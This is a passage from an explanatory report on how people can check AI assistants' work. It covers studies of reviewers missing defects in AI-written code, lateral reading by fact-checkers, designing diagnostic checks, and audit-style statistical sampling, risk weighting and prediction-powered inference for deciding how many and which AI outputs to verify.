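Asking people how thoroughly they checked was a little more useful, provided each person's answers were compared with one another. Sixteen participants repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on average for the one they repaired. Finding a defect may make people feel they were thorough, so it is unclear whether a reviewer could use the rating to predict which defects were missed.

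Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and their repair rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checking about as often as before, but with more success. When they had evidence that exposed a defect, they failed to recognise it in 4 of 15 cases in the first round and 1 of 20 in the second. After adjusting for task difficulty, Dissanayake and colleagues found clear gains in recognising and repairing defects, but the apparent gain in choosing relevant checks could have been due to chance. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap, so the improvement may come partly from learning what kind of experiment it was.

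A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came right after a task with failed checks, participants repaired it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they repaired it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. If it holds up, an overseer who has just caught an error should write down the check that would catch it again, because their suspicion may not last until the next error.

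It is hard to say how often people would miss such defects at work. Four of the six outputs each person received were faulty, and reviewers who rarely see an error may look less carefully. But some participants said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. The functions were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and the overall repair rate depends heavily on which six they chose. The experiment also didn't test whether teaching people to design better checks would help.

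### Leaving the page

Readers can check a written claim by comparing it with evidence from elsewhere, though they can't run it like code. To see how people do this, Wineburg and McGrew asked 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates to think aloud while evaluating live websites (*Lateral Reading*, 2017). The full study appeared in a journal as *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019).

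In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles about bullying from two medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has between 200 and 500 members. Its article had an official-looking logo, an abstract, references and a doctor's name. All the fact-checkers considered the Academy more reliable, while half of the historians wouldn't clearly choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

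The fact-checkers spent an average of 32 seconds on the College's page before leaving it to find out who ran the organisation. Historians who left took 88 seconds and students 100, and two historians and nine students never left. Wineburg and McGrew use the term lateral reading for the fact-checkers' approach of opening new browser tabs to see what other sources say about an unfamiliar site. They contrast it with vertical reading, or judging a site by what is on its own pages.

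Seven of the ten historians remarked on the College's references. But a small campaigning group can cite respected journals as easily as a large professional body can, so the references do little to distinguish them. Independent accounts of the two would probably be very different, so looking for such an account is a much more diagnostic check. Checklists for evaluating websites can share the weakness of the historians' approach. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* contrasts lateral reading with a checklist called CRAAP, whose questions about currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose encourage people to read the original page closely.

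Another task involved a website about the minimum wage. Its owner described itself as a non-profit research organisation, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the organisation. All ten fact-checkers traced the site to the firm, in an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds. Six historians also did so, taking about 6 minutes, and the 40% of students who succeeded took about 7.

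Leaving the page quickly was not enough, though. When Wineburg and McGrew asked who had paid for a lawsuit against teacher tenure, students found the name fastest, in 1 minute 42 seconds, while fact-checkers took 2 minutes 8 seconds. But the fact-checkers chose their sources more carefully and confirmed what they found, and they scored 3.6 out of 4 for the quality of their conclusions, compared with 2.3 for the students. Searching outside a site provides independent evidence only if someone else wrote the pages it leads to. In the minimum-wage task, one historian searched outside the site but got a page of results published by the organisation behind it.

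The groups were small, and two of the historians worked much like the fact-checkers. Lateral reading was also likely to succeed in these tasks because other people had already investigated the organisations. A figure in a new report may have no outside coverage, so an overseer would have to go to the original data. The best place to look also depends on the question. In *Internet or Archive*, a related comparison on a disputed historical claim, McGrew identified successful approaches among both fact-checkers and historians.

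An overseer who uses lateral reading on an assistant's report can look up a cited source's publisher to see whether the source deserves trust. The overseer may also need to open the source, since that is the only way to see whether it supports the claim, and an assistant can cite an excellent source for a claim that the source never makes.

### Can people learn to do this?

Training helps, but how much varies widely. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) describes a trial with about 500 high-school students, half of whom received six 50-minute lessons in checking websites. The students who took the lessons doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious sites, but still earned only half the possible points.

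*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to judge sources. Lateral reading had the largest average effect, at 0.55 standard deviations, but the effect in a new study could plausibly range from −0.34 to 1.44, so another course might achieve nothing. As in the coding experiment, people can improve how they check without reaching a better verdict. Across all the teaching methods, training improved how people searched by 0.51 standard deviations but their judgements of credibility by only 0.29.

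Short lessons have done less well. In *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, Martini, Floris and colleagues showed some of their 2,288 Italian students a 20-minute video on lateral reading. The video did not significantly improve their ability to tell scientific Instagram posts from pseudoscientific ones, though it seemed to help indirectly by getting a small number of students to read laterally. In *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a trial with 2,666 German adults, brief training produced small improvements. Two weeks later, the trained and untrained groups had all improved and were no longer distinguishable.

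*Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that searching for information about false news could increase belief in it by about 20%. The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality results. An overseer who pastes an assistant's claim into a search engine could find pages that repeat the same mistake and count them as confirmation.

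### How to design a check

To design a diagnostic check, the overseer first names a specific way the work could be wrong. An overseer who suspects that the assistant used the wrong year for a revenue figure knows what to check, unlike one who only suspects that the figure might be wrong. The overseer can find possible errors by going through each requirement in the original request and asking what would happen if the assistant had misread it. One participant in the coding experiment noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored the difference between upper and lower case. They tested this, and the code failed.

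Before running a check, the overseer predicts what it would show if the work were right and if it were wrong. If the two predictions are the same, the overseer can skip the check. Suppose an assistant's report says that a company's revenue grew by 12%, from $500 million to $560 million. Recalculating the percentage gives 12% even if $500 million is the figure for the wrong year. The previous year's accounts would probably reveal that mistake by showing a different figure. If they showed $530 million, growth would be only 5.7%.

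Writing the predictions down probably helps. In five of the coding cases, people looked at output that showed the defect and didn't notice it. Someone who has written "the total should be zero" is less likely to accept a total of $50. Nobody tested this in the experiment. In Recchia and colleagues' study, writing down probabilities beforehand did not prevent confirmation bias, but a probability is easier to reconcile with new evidence than an exact result is.

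The overseer then runs the check, where possible using evidence the assistant didn't produce. Testing one suspicion at a time works best. If a single test combines a refund, a cancelled charge and a duplicate entry, two faults could cancel each other out, and a failure wouldn't show which part of the code was responsible.

A mismatch could be a false alarm. For example, the company may have restated its earlier revenue after selling a division, so both $500 million and $530 million could be correct in different documents. A match rules out the named error but not others. If the assistant repairs an error, the overseer needs to run the same check again, because participants in four of the coding cases recognised the defect but still handed in faulty code.

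When an overseer doesn't have time to test every suspicion, the most likely one isn't always the best to test first. Suppose one error has a 4% chance of being present and takes four minutes to test for, while another has a 3% chance and takes one minute. If both errors would do the same harm and both tests are reliable, the second test finds three times as many errors per minute on average.

Some claims are too vague to test. If an assistant writes that "research generally supports" a treatment, finding three favourable studies proves little, because three could exist even if most research was unfavourable. The overseer could instead look for a large trial or systematic review that found no benefit. If they don't find one, the more thorough the search was, the more that result tells them. If the overseer can't think of any finding that would count against the claim, they could ask the assistant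 to make it more specific before spending time checking it.

### Tests proposed by the assistant

Thinking of ways the work could fail is often the hardest part of checking it, and an assistant can list twenty in a few seconds. Such a list could help people who would otherwise run only generic checks or test the wrong risk. But they might also leave the assistant to decide whether the list is complete. In the coding experiment, one participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases, while another asked it to write tests and then ran them. Dissanayake and colleagues consider delegating tests reasonable if people understand what the tests cover, can see what they leave out and can interpret the results.

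To judge what is missing, the overseer needs a list of requirements from another source, such as the original request. They can ask the assistant which test covers each requirement and look for gaps. For the billing function, this would take a few minutes and should show whether any test includes a refund. As with a reading checklist, it is better to make this list first.

The overseer also has to know the right answer. If the assistant treats refunds as having no effect on the total, it may write a test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund but give the expected total as $50 instead of $0. The faulty code then passes, even though the test covers the right case. The overseer would catch this by working out the expected result from the request before running the test. If there are hundreds of tests, they could do this for those where an error would do the most harm.

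Overseers can also judge a set of tests by breaking the work on purpose. In mutation testing, programmers introduce a fault, such as making the code ignore refunds, and see whether any test fails. If none does, the tests could not have caught that fault in the original either. This can run automatically with many small faults, so it takes little of the overseer's time, but it doesn't reveal requirements that both the code and the tests leave out.

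These precautions still depend on the overseer understanding the task. In the interviews, one participant said they understood the expected output but not all of the code, so they accepted the code and ran the test cases. That can be enough if the tests cover the requirements and someone other than the assistant has worked out the expected results. An overseer who can't judge either of these would do better to spend the time finding someone who can.

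## How many claims should be spot-checked, and which?

Even a well-designed check takes minutes, so the overseer of the 40-claim report doesn't have time to check every claim. They can instead spot-check the report by verifying some of the claims and using the results to judge the rest. How much they learn depends on how many claims they check and how they choose them.

### The chance of finding a false claim

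Suppose the overseer skips the reading and spends the whole hour verifying. At five minutes per claim, they can check 12 of the 40, chosen at random. Assume for now that checking a false claim always exposes it. The overseer finds nothing only if both false claims are among the 28 left unchecked. The first is there with probability 28/40 and, if so, the second is there with probability 27/39. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

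1 − (28 × 27)/(40 × 39) ≈ 52%.

| Claims checked | Time (minutes) | Chance of finding at least one false claim | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 36% | 4% |
| 12 | 60 | 52% | 8% |
| 20 | 100 | 76% | 24% |
| 31 | 155 | 95% | 60% |

These figures hold only if the claims are chosen at random, for example by numbering them and letting a computer pick. People who pick claims haphazardly may avoid those that look tedious to check. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), a guide to auditing US federal agencies, warns that auditors can't calculate the precision of a haphazard sample. It also tells them to count a selected item as an error if they can't test it in any suitable way. Likewise, an overseer who can't find the source for a selected claim should count that claim as an error, not swap it for an easier one.

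### What a clean sample supports

When an overseer checks a random sample of claims and finds no errors, the sample size determines how high the error rate could still plausibly be. If a share *p* of a large set of claims is false, the probability that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 5% and *n* = 59, this is just under 5%, so 59 clean checks support an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 clean checks.

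A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answers. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Sixty checks that find no errors rule out an error rate above about 5%, and 300 rule out a rate above about 1%. The same calculation gives Lijo's figure of 352 clean drafts, the number needed to show that checking was no longer worthwhile.

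The 95% measures how reliable the method is, not how likely the assistant is to be good. Suppose nine in ten assistants have a 5% error rate and the rest make no errors. An assistant that passes 59 checks still has about a 30% chance of being one with the 5% error rate.

Each error found in the sample raises the upper limit on the error rate. For 60 checks, the tables in *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, give an upper limit at 95% confidence of 4.9% if no items are wrong, 7.7% if one is, and 10.2% if two are. To support a rate below 5%, an auditor needs 93 checks if they plan to tolerate one error and 124 if they plan to tolerate two.

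Requiring a sample with no errors can also reject good assistants. An assistant with a 1% error rate gets through 59 checks without an error only 55% of the time. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, treats wrongly rejecting sound accounts mainly as a matter of efficiency, because further work would ordinarily correct the mistake, whereas wrongly accepting bad accounts is a failure of the audit. The standard also requires auditors to consider the cause of each error, which matters when one cause, such as a misread table, can produce several errors.

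Batch size has little effect on the number of checks needed unless the batch is small. An overseer who receives fifty 40-claim reports has 2,000 claims to judge, and 58 clean checks are enough to rule out an error rate of 5% or more. Ruling out the same rate in a single report, where 5% is two false claims out of 40, takes 31 clean checks. Learning the assistant's error rate therefore takes far fewer checks than clearing each report, though it doesn't reveal which reports contain the errors.

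The 58 claims have to come from the whole batch. Suppose every claim in one of 20 reports is wrong and the other 19 are sound. An overseer who picks two reports at random and checks all 80 of their claims will miss the bad report 90% of the time. If they instead pick 80 claims at random from all the reports, they will miss it less than 2% of the time.

### The audit risk model

Auditors rarely rely on a sample alone. To decide how much testing to do, they use the audit risk model:

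audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Inherent risk is the chance of a serious misstatement before anyone tries to prevent or catch it. Control risk is the chance that the company's safeguards fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. The auditor decides how much audit risk is acceptable, estimates inherent risk and control risk, and solves for detection risk.

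An overseer can use the model for a large batch of claims. Say they consider an error rate of 5% or more serious, and accept a 5% chance that the batch has a serious error rate and they approve it anyway. The table uses invented figures and adds one source of assurance at a time.

| What the overseer relies on | Acceptable chance that the spot checks miss the problem | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|
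| Spot checks alone, assuming the batch is bad | 5% | 59 |
| Also a 50% chance that the batch was sound from the start | 10% | 45 |
| Also an automated source check that misses 40% of bad batches | 25% | 28 |
| Also a read-through that misses half of the remaining bad batches | 50% | 14 |

If the estimates are right, the automated check and the read-through together cut the number of verifications needed from 45 to 14, but the estimates are hard to get right. AICPA suggests a control risk of 20% to 70% for safeguards that deserve moderate reliance. In the last row of the table, the overseer would need no spot checks at a control risk of 20%, but 25 spot checks at 70%. Both AICPA and PCAOB say that the model isn't meant as a complete mathematical formula.

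Multiplying the factors is valid if each one is conditional on the ones before it, although a common objection is that it treats them as independent. Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) gives the example of two firms with identical controls, one inherently riskier. The same controls are more likely to let a serious misstatement through at the riskier firm, so an auditor who looks only at the controls will underestimate its control risk. To account for this dependence, the overseer has to estimate how often reading catches the problems that the automated check missed, not how often it catches problems in general.

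The two can be very different. An automated check is likely to catch invented sources but miss plausible misreadings, which readers also overlook. If reading misses 90% of the bad batches that get past the automated check, rather than 50%, the overseer needs 25 clean checks. With only 14, the chance that the batch is bad and the overseer approves it is almost 9% instead of 5%.

*The Audit Risk Model* (Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler, 2000) tested whether experienced auditors take this into account. The auditors' earlier risk assessments helped considerably to predict their later ones, which suggests they don't judge the factors separately. That supports the way auditors use the model, but it doesn't show their estimates are accurate. An overseer of a new AI system also has much less experience than these auditors.

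A 5% audit risk means a 5% chance that a batch is both bad and approved. This is easy to confuse with the share of approved batches that are bad, which would be about 9% if half of all batches were bad and every sound one passed.

### Weighting claims by the cost of an error

So far every claim has had the same chance of selection, although some false claims would do far more harm than others. Auditors deal with this through monetary-unit sampling, which gives every dollar in the accounts an equal chance of selection. The auditor examines the whole transaction that contains a selected dollar, so a $10,000 invoice has ten times as many chances of being examined as a $1,000 one.

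The auditor sets the spacing between selected dollars by dividing the largest tolerable error by three, the same three as in the rule of three. In AICPA's example, the accounts total $500,000 and the auditor can tolerate $15,000 of error, so the spacing is $5,000, which gives 100 selections. The auditor picks a random starting point in the first $5,000, such as the 2,000th dollar, then takes the 7,000th, the 12,000th and so on.

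For an AI-written report, the overseer can replace each dollar with a minute that would be lost if a claim were false. Suppose 4,000 minutes would be lost if all 40 claims were false, and the overseer has time for eight checks. The interval is then 500 minutes.

| Claims | Cost of each if false (minutes) | Total cost (minutes) | Chance of checking each | Average number checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
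| 4 key claims | 500 | 2,000 | 100% | 4 |
| 16 supporting claims | 100 | 1,600 | 20% | 3.2 |
| 20 minor claims | 20 | 400 | 4% | 0.8 |

If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, and catching a false claim saves all the time it would have wasted, these eight checks save 117 minutes on average. Eight checks chosen with equal chances would save 40. Checking the eight claims that would waste the most time if false would save 120, but sampling lets the overseer draw a conclusion about all the claims, including the minor ones.

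Eight checks are too few for a strong conclusion, but the method works well for a batch of reports. Fifty such reports put a total of 200,000 minutes at risk. If the overseer can tolerate false claims that account for 5% of that, or 10,000 minutes, the interval is 3,333 minutes and they need 60 checks. On average, half of these checks fall on the key claims, which are a tenth of all claims. If all 60 are clean, the overseer can be 95% confident that false claims account for less than 5% of the minutes at risk.

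The method depends on the overseer's estimate of how much each claim matters. GAO generally recommends the method when no item can be misstated by more than its recorded amount. An invoice for $1,000 can't be overstated by more than $1,000, but a claim that looked minor could turn out to support the whole conclusion.

Sampling the claims in a report also can't reveal what the report leaves out. Similarly, the PCAOB notes that an auditor looking for unrecorded sales has to start from records such as shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the books. An overseer worried about omissions can pick random passages from the source documents and check whether the report covers the important ones.

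### Checking difficult claims more often

Claims also differ in how likely they are to be wrong. In stratified sampling, the overseer divides them into groups, samples each group separately, and combines the results according to the groups' sizes. The Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides a fixed number of checks so that the estimate of the overall error rate is as precise as possible. Group *h* gets

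*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ*NS*,

where *n* is the total number of checks, *N*ₕ is the number of claims in the group, and *S*ₕ is the standard deviation within it. Σ*NS* adds up *N* × *S* over all the groups. For claims that are either true or false, *S*ₕ is √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)), where *p*ₕ is the group's error rate. A group gets more checks if it is larger or if its results are harder to predict.

Suppose a batch has 1,600 claims copied from sources, of which about 1% are false, and 400 calculated figures, of which about 20% are false. The standard deviations are 0.0995 and 0.4, so *N* × *S* is 159 for copied claims and 160 for calculated figures. With 100 checks, each group gets 50, although there are four times as many copied claims.

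| How the overseer divides 100 checks | Copied claims | Calculations | Standard error of the overall error rate | False claims found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the groups | about 80 | about 20 | 2.1 points | 4.8 |
| In proportion to group size | 80 | 20 | 2.0 points | 4.8 |
| Neyman allocation | 50 | 50 | 1.6 points | 10.5 |

A simple random sample would need about 180 checks to be as precise. If calculations take longer to check, the overseer can divide each group's share by the square root of the time per check, so a group whose checks take four times as long gets half the weight.

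The allocation depends on the error rates the overseer is trying to learn. Rough guesses will do, but a guess of zero would leave a group with no checks, so every group should get at least a few. The standard errors are also only a rough guide when errors are rare. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that errors in accounts and vote counts are usually zero or small but occasionally large, which can make standard approximations very inaccurate.

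### Stopping early

Extending a sample after finding an error makes an overseer more likely to accept a bad batch. Suppose they plan 59 checks, find an error on the tenth, and decide to go on to 93 and accept the batch if there are no more errors, because the table for a single sample allows one error in 93. This gives the batch a second chance to pass, so if the true error rate is 5%, they accept it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

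Sequential sampling builds these extra chances into the plan. The AICPA gives a plan with up to four stages for an auditor who wants to conclude with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

| Items checked so far | Accept if the total number of errors is | Continue if it is | Stop and rely less on the controls if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 4 |
| 101 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 |
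| 152 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 203 | 0 to 3 | not applicable | 4 |

A single error-free sample would need only 45 items at this confidence level, so the option to continue adds five checks to the first stage. When the true error rate is 0.5%, this plan takes an average of 65 checks, compared with 77 for a fixed plan that allows for one error.

In a risk-limiting audit, election officials draw ballots at random and compare them with the reported result until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong outcome stand. In 2026, officials in all 159 Georgia counties hand counted randomly selected ballots after a primary runoff, according to The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026).

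An auditor can decide when to stop by treating the audit as a series of bets. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to accounts. A gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Suppose an election's reported result is 60% to 40%. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets a fifth of their current money that each ballot is for the reported winner. A correct bet multiplies their money by 1.2, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.8.

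If the election was really a tie, these bets are fair, and if the reported winner lost, they are worse than fair. Either way, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, so the auditor can safely stop there. If the reported result is correct, reaching $20 takes about 150 ballots on average. For a result of 52% to 48%, with stakes of 4%, it takes about 3,700.

An overseer can bet against a 5% error rate in the same way. They start a running total at 1, multiply it by 0.99/0.95 for each true claim and by 0.01/0.05 for each false one, and accept the batch if the total reaches 20. These factors suit an assistant whose real error rate is about 1%. If every checked claim is true, the overseer needs 73 checks, 14 more than in the fixed plan. One false claim divides the total by five, which raises the number of checks to 113. In return, the overseer can look at the results after every check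 and continue for as long as they like without exceeding the 5% risk.

### Random or risk-based selection

All of these methods give every claim a known chance of selection. An overseer can often find more errors by checking the claims that look suspicious, including those the assistant seems unsure about, but they can't apply the error rate among those claims to the rest. GAO says it is incorrect for auditors to project results from items they chose because they seemed risky onto items they didn't test.

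The US Internal Revenue Service keeps its random audits separate from the audits it uses to recover money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes about 15,000 research audits a year on randomly selected tax returns. The agency uses these to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, discover new kinds of misreporting and train the model that scores returns for risk. The audits meant to recover money go mostly to returns with high risk scores. Critics object that random audits burden people who have paid correctly.

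Henderson and colleagues used past research audits to test ways of combining random and targeted selection of tax returns. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered a lot of money but gave a substantially biased estimate of total underpayment. Adding even a small number of random audits greatly reduced the bias. They also designed a method that favours risky returns while giving every return a known chance of selection, which removes the bias. It recovered about as much money as the other methods, but its estimates varied more.

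In a hypothetical batch of 2,000 claims, 100 are false. The overseer marks 200 claims as risky, and 40 of these are false. The other 60 false claims are among the 1,800 that look safe. The table shows four ways to use 100 checks and what the overseer gives up with each.

| Checks on risky claims | Random checks | False claims found on average | Error rate that a clean random sample would rule out |
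|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, from all claims | 5 | 3%, for all claims |
| 50 | 50, from the claims that look safe | 11.7 | 6%, for those claims |
| 80 | 20, from the claims that look safe | 16.7 | 14%, for those claims |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | none |

An overseer can start with the error rate they need to rule out among the claims that look safe. If it is 5%, they set aside 59 random checks and use the other 41 on risky claims, which finds about 10 false claims on average. If the random checks turn up several errors, the overseer needs to revise their idea of which claims are risky.

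With an even split, the overseer can still estimate the rate for the whole batch by weighting each error by the inverse of its claim's chance of selection. They check one in four of the risky claims and one in 36 of the others. If they find ten false claims among the risky ones and two among the others, the estimate is 10 × 4 + 2 × 36 = 112 false claims, or 5.6%. Without weighting, 12 errors in 100 checks would give 12%. But each error in the second group counts as 36, so one more or one fewer changes the estimate by almost two percentage points.

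An overseer learns very little from random checks of a single report. If they check eight of its 40 claims at random and all are true, they still can't rule out with 95% confidence that 11 of the 40 are false. They should instead choose most of the eight because they are likely to be false or would do harm if they were, and pick one at random. If fifty reports of equal length arrive each week, the random picks give a random sample of 50 claims a week. If all 50 are true, the assistant's error rate is probably below 6%. After four weeks without a false claim in the sample, it is probably below 1.5%, provided that the assistant and its work haven't changed. Random checks also prevent the assistant from being sure that any particular claim will go unchecked.

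Accountants often combine the methods in a similar way. In an example from the AICPA, an auditor examines a company's five largest customer balances in full and samples 110 of the others. The five contain $1,000 of overstatement, which the auditor counts as is. The sample contains $7,050, which the auditor projects to about $36,300 across all the smaller balances. The total of $37,300 is well below the $130,000 the auditor could tolerate.

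### When the check itself misses errors

The PCAOB separates the risk that a sample is unrepresentative from the risk that the auditor examines a faulty item and misses the fault. A larger sample reduces only the first. According to its standard, good planning and supervision can make the second negligible, and the audit risk model assumes that they have. An overseer of AI output has less reason to assume this. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people repaired only 39% of the silent defects, even though they could test the code as much as they liked.

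Suppose a check catches only 70% of the false claims it is applied to, and never flags a true one.

| | Perfect check | Check that catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one of two false claims with 12 checks out of 40 | 52% | 38% |
| The same chance when checking all 40 claims | 100% | 91% |
| Clean checks needed to support an error rate below 5% | 59 | 85 |
| Clean checks needed to support an error rate below 1% | 299 | 427 |

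If a check catches only a share *s* of errors, the rule of three becomes 3/(*sn*). For *s* = 70%, that is about 4.3/*n*, so 59 clean checks rule out error rates above about 7%, compared with 5% if the check caught every error. When the overseer does find errors, dividing the observed rate by *s* gives an estimate of the true rate. If 3.5% of claims fail a check that catches 70% of errors, the best estimate of the true error rate is 5%.

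The overseer seldom knows *s* exactly. Catching 15 of 20 planted errors, as in the earlier example, is consistent with a true detection rate from about 51% to 91%, so supporting an error rate below 5% could take from 65 to 116 clean checks. The formula also treats every error as equally easy to catch. If the check cannot reveal a certain kind of error, such as a misreading that appears in both the report and the source used to check it, no number of clean checks can rule that error out.

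False alarms inflate the estimated error rate. If the check wrongly flags 2% of true claims and the assistant's error rate is 1%, about three in four flagged claims are actually true. Even an assistant that made no errors would have only a 30% chance of getting through 59 such checks without a flag. Because flags are rare, the overseer usually has time to check each one again more carefully before counting it as an error.

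Checking each claim more carefully would leave time for fewer claims. If a five-minute check catches 70% of errors, a check that catches all of them finds more errors per hour only if it takes less than about seven minutes.

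## Which outputs in a large batch deserve attention?

An overseer who checks a random sample learns how often an assistant is wrong but spends most of the time on sound work. An overseer who has time to check only twenty of a thousand outputs would rather pick the ones where a check will change something. Finding them requires a signal that is quick to get for every output, such as the assistant's stated confidence or the verdict of a second model that judges the whole batch (an AI judge).

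### Uncertainty and disagreement

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, developers choose to label the examples likely to teach a model the most. The most common method, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples the model is least sure about. If a spam filter gives one email a 52% chance of being spam and another a 99% chance, a person's label on the first will probably teach it more. Developers can also run several models and label the examples the models disagree on. A more demanding method is to calculate the expected value of information, which is how much each possible answer would improve later decisions, weighted by how likely that answer is.

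Overseers can easily collect and use two signals, uncertainty and disagreement, without any training. For example, Jain and colleagues gave people the 280 sentences on which repeated runs of their fact-checker agreed least. But a model may be unsure about a question that nobody can settle, and models trained on similar data may give the same wrong answer. Neither signal measures how much an error would matter.

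### When stakes and time enter

The expected value of information does include the stakes. An overseer who doesn't check an output will accept or reject it, whichever costs less on average. With *q*, *M* and *F* again standing for the chance of an error, the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, a check that always gives the right verdict saves

min(*qM*, (1 − *q*)*F*)

before subtracting the time it takes. The table applies this to four invented outputs, with all costs in minutes.

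| Output | Chance of an error | Cost of accepting a faulty output | Cost of rejecting a sound output | Time to check | Average saving from a check | Saving per minute of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal memo | 50% | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Press release | 90% | 600 | 90 | 20 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Contract summary | 10% | 600 | 90 | 20 | 60 | 3.0 |
| Change to payment code | 2% | 4,500 | 120 | 15 | 90 | 6.0 |

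An overseer using uncertainty sampling would check the memo first, although that takes 15 minutes and saves only 10. The overseer is surest about the payment code, yet checking it gives the best return. The press release is so likely to be wrong that the overseer should send it back without checking it. With 35 minutes, the overseer should check only the payment code and the contract summary.

The stakes also depend on how much later work builds on an output. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) examines where to put human checks in a long AI workflow and concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the gaps between checks should stay the same or grow as the work goes on. Its tests used literature reviews and website construction. An overseer who can check three of ten stages would therefore not save all three checks for the end.

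### Two or three aspects of a paper

*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) compares choosing by value with choosing by disagreement in an experiment on about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. The researchers divided peer review into ten aspects, such as novelty and experimental design, and had a language model score each paper on all ten. A selection rule then chose which aspects would also get human judgements, and a statistical model combined these judgements with the language model's scores to predict the reviewers' average score.

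Under the linear model, the value of a human judgement on an aspect depends on how much people's views of that aspect vary in ways the AI's scores don't predict, and how strongly that remaining variation predicts the final score. An aspect on which people and the AI often disagree is a poor choice for human judgement if it hardly affects the verdict.

When GPT-5-mini gave a final score directly, it was off by 1.9 points on average. A statistical model that used only the AI's scores for the ten aspects was off by about 0.7, and adding human judgements on a single well-chosen aspect brought this below 0.55. With AI scores from either of two GPT models, human judgements on two or three aspects were enough to predict the final score as well as human judgements on all ten without AI. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores were less accurate, it took four or five. The rule based on disagreement between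 AI and people did worse than the rules based on value.

Choosing the same aspects for every paper also worked better than adapting the choice to each paper. With GPT-5-mini and one of the prediction methods, the average error was 0.524 for the fixed choice and 0.544 for the adaptive one. Tan and colleagues attribute this to too few papers to learn a good adaptive rule. An organisation with a short record of past reviews may do better with a fixed list of things to check. In this experiment, the aspects selected most often were the rigour of the evidence and the originality of the work.

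The saving in human effort is less certain. A language model extracted the human judgements from complete reviews, so no reviewer stopped after judging two aspects. A reviewer who disliked a paper may have written harshly about every aspect, so their comments on even one could reveal the overall verdict. A reviewer would also have to read much of the paper to judge its rigour, so a fifth of the judgements could take far more than a fifth of the time. The target was also the reviewers' score, which is not the same as the paper's quality.

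### Estimating the error rate from selective checks

Choosing outputs for their value makes the results unrepresentative. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which develops a method for choosing labels one at a time, warns that averaging labels collected this way can bias the estimate. The overseer can correct for this, as with the risky claims in the spot-checking example, by weighting each result by the inverse of its chance of selection, as long as every output had some chance of being selected.

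The overseer can also use an AI judge's verdicts on the outputs they don't check. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model judges every item, and people check a small random sample and use it to correct the model's average.

Suppose an assistant has produced 2,000 outputs, of which 200 contain an error, and an AI judge marks 220, or 11%, as faulty. The overseer checks 100 at random and finds that the judge marked two sound outputs as faulty and passed one faulty output, so it overcounted by one in 100. Subtracting one percentage point gives an estimated error rate of 10%.

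The human checks now measure the judge's mistakes instead of the assistant's. If the judge is wrong on 3% of outputs and the assistant on 10%, there is less variation to measure, so the standard error falls from 2.9 points to 1.7. Without the judge, the overseer would need about 270 random checks to be as precise. But a judge that was wrong on 9% of outputs would not improve the precision. And if the assistant made errors in only 1% of its outputs, the judge would have to be right about 99% of the time for its verdicts to help, unless the overseer gave them less weight.

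Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine the AI judge with unequal chances of selection. Let *f* be the judge's verdict on an output (1 for faulty, 0 for sound), *Y* the overseer's verdict, and *π* the output's chance of a check. Each unchecked output contributes *f* to the estimate, each checked output contributes

*f* + (*Y* − *f*)/*π*,

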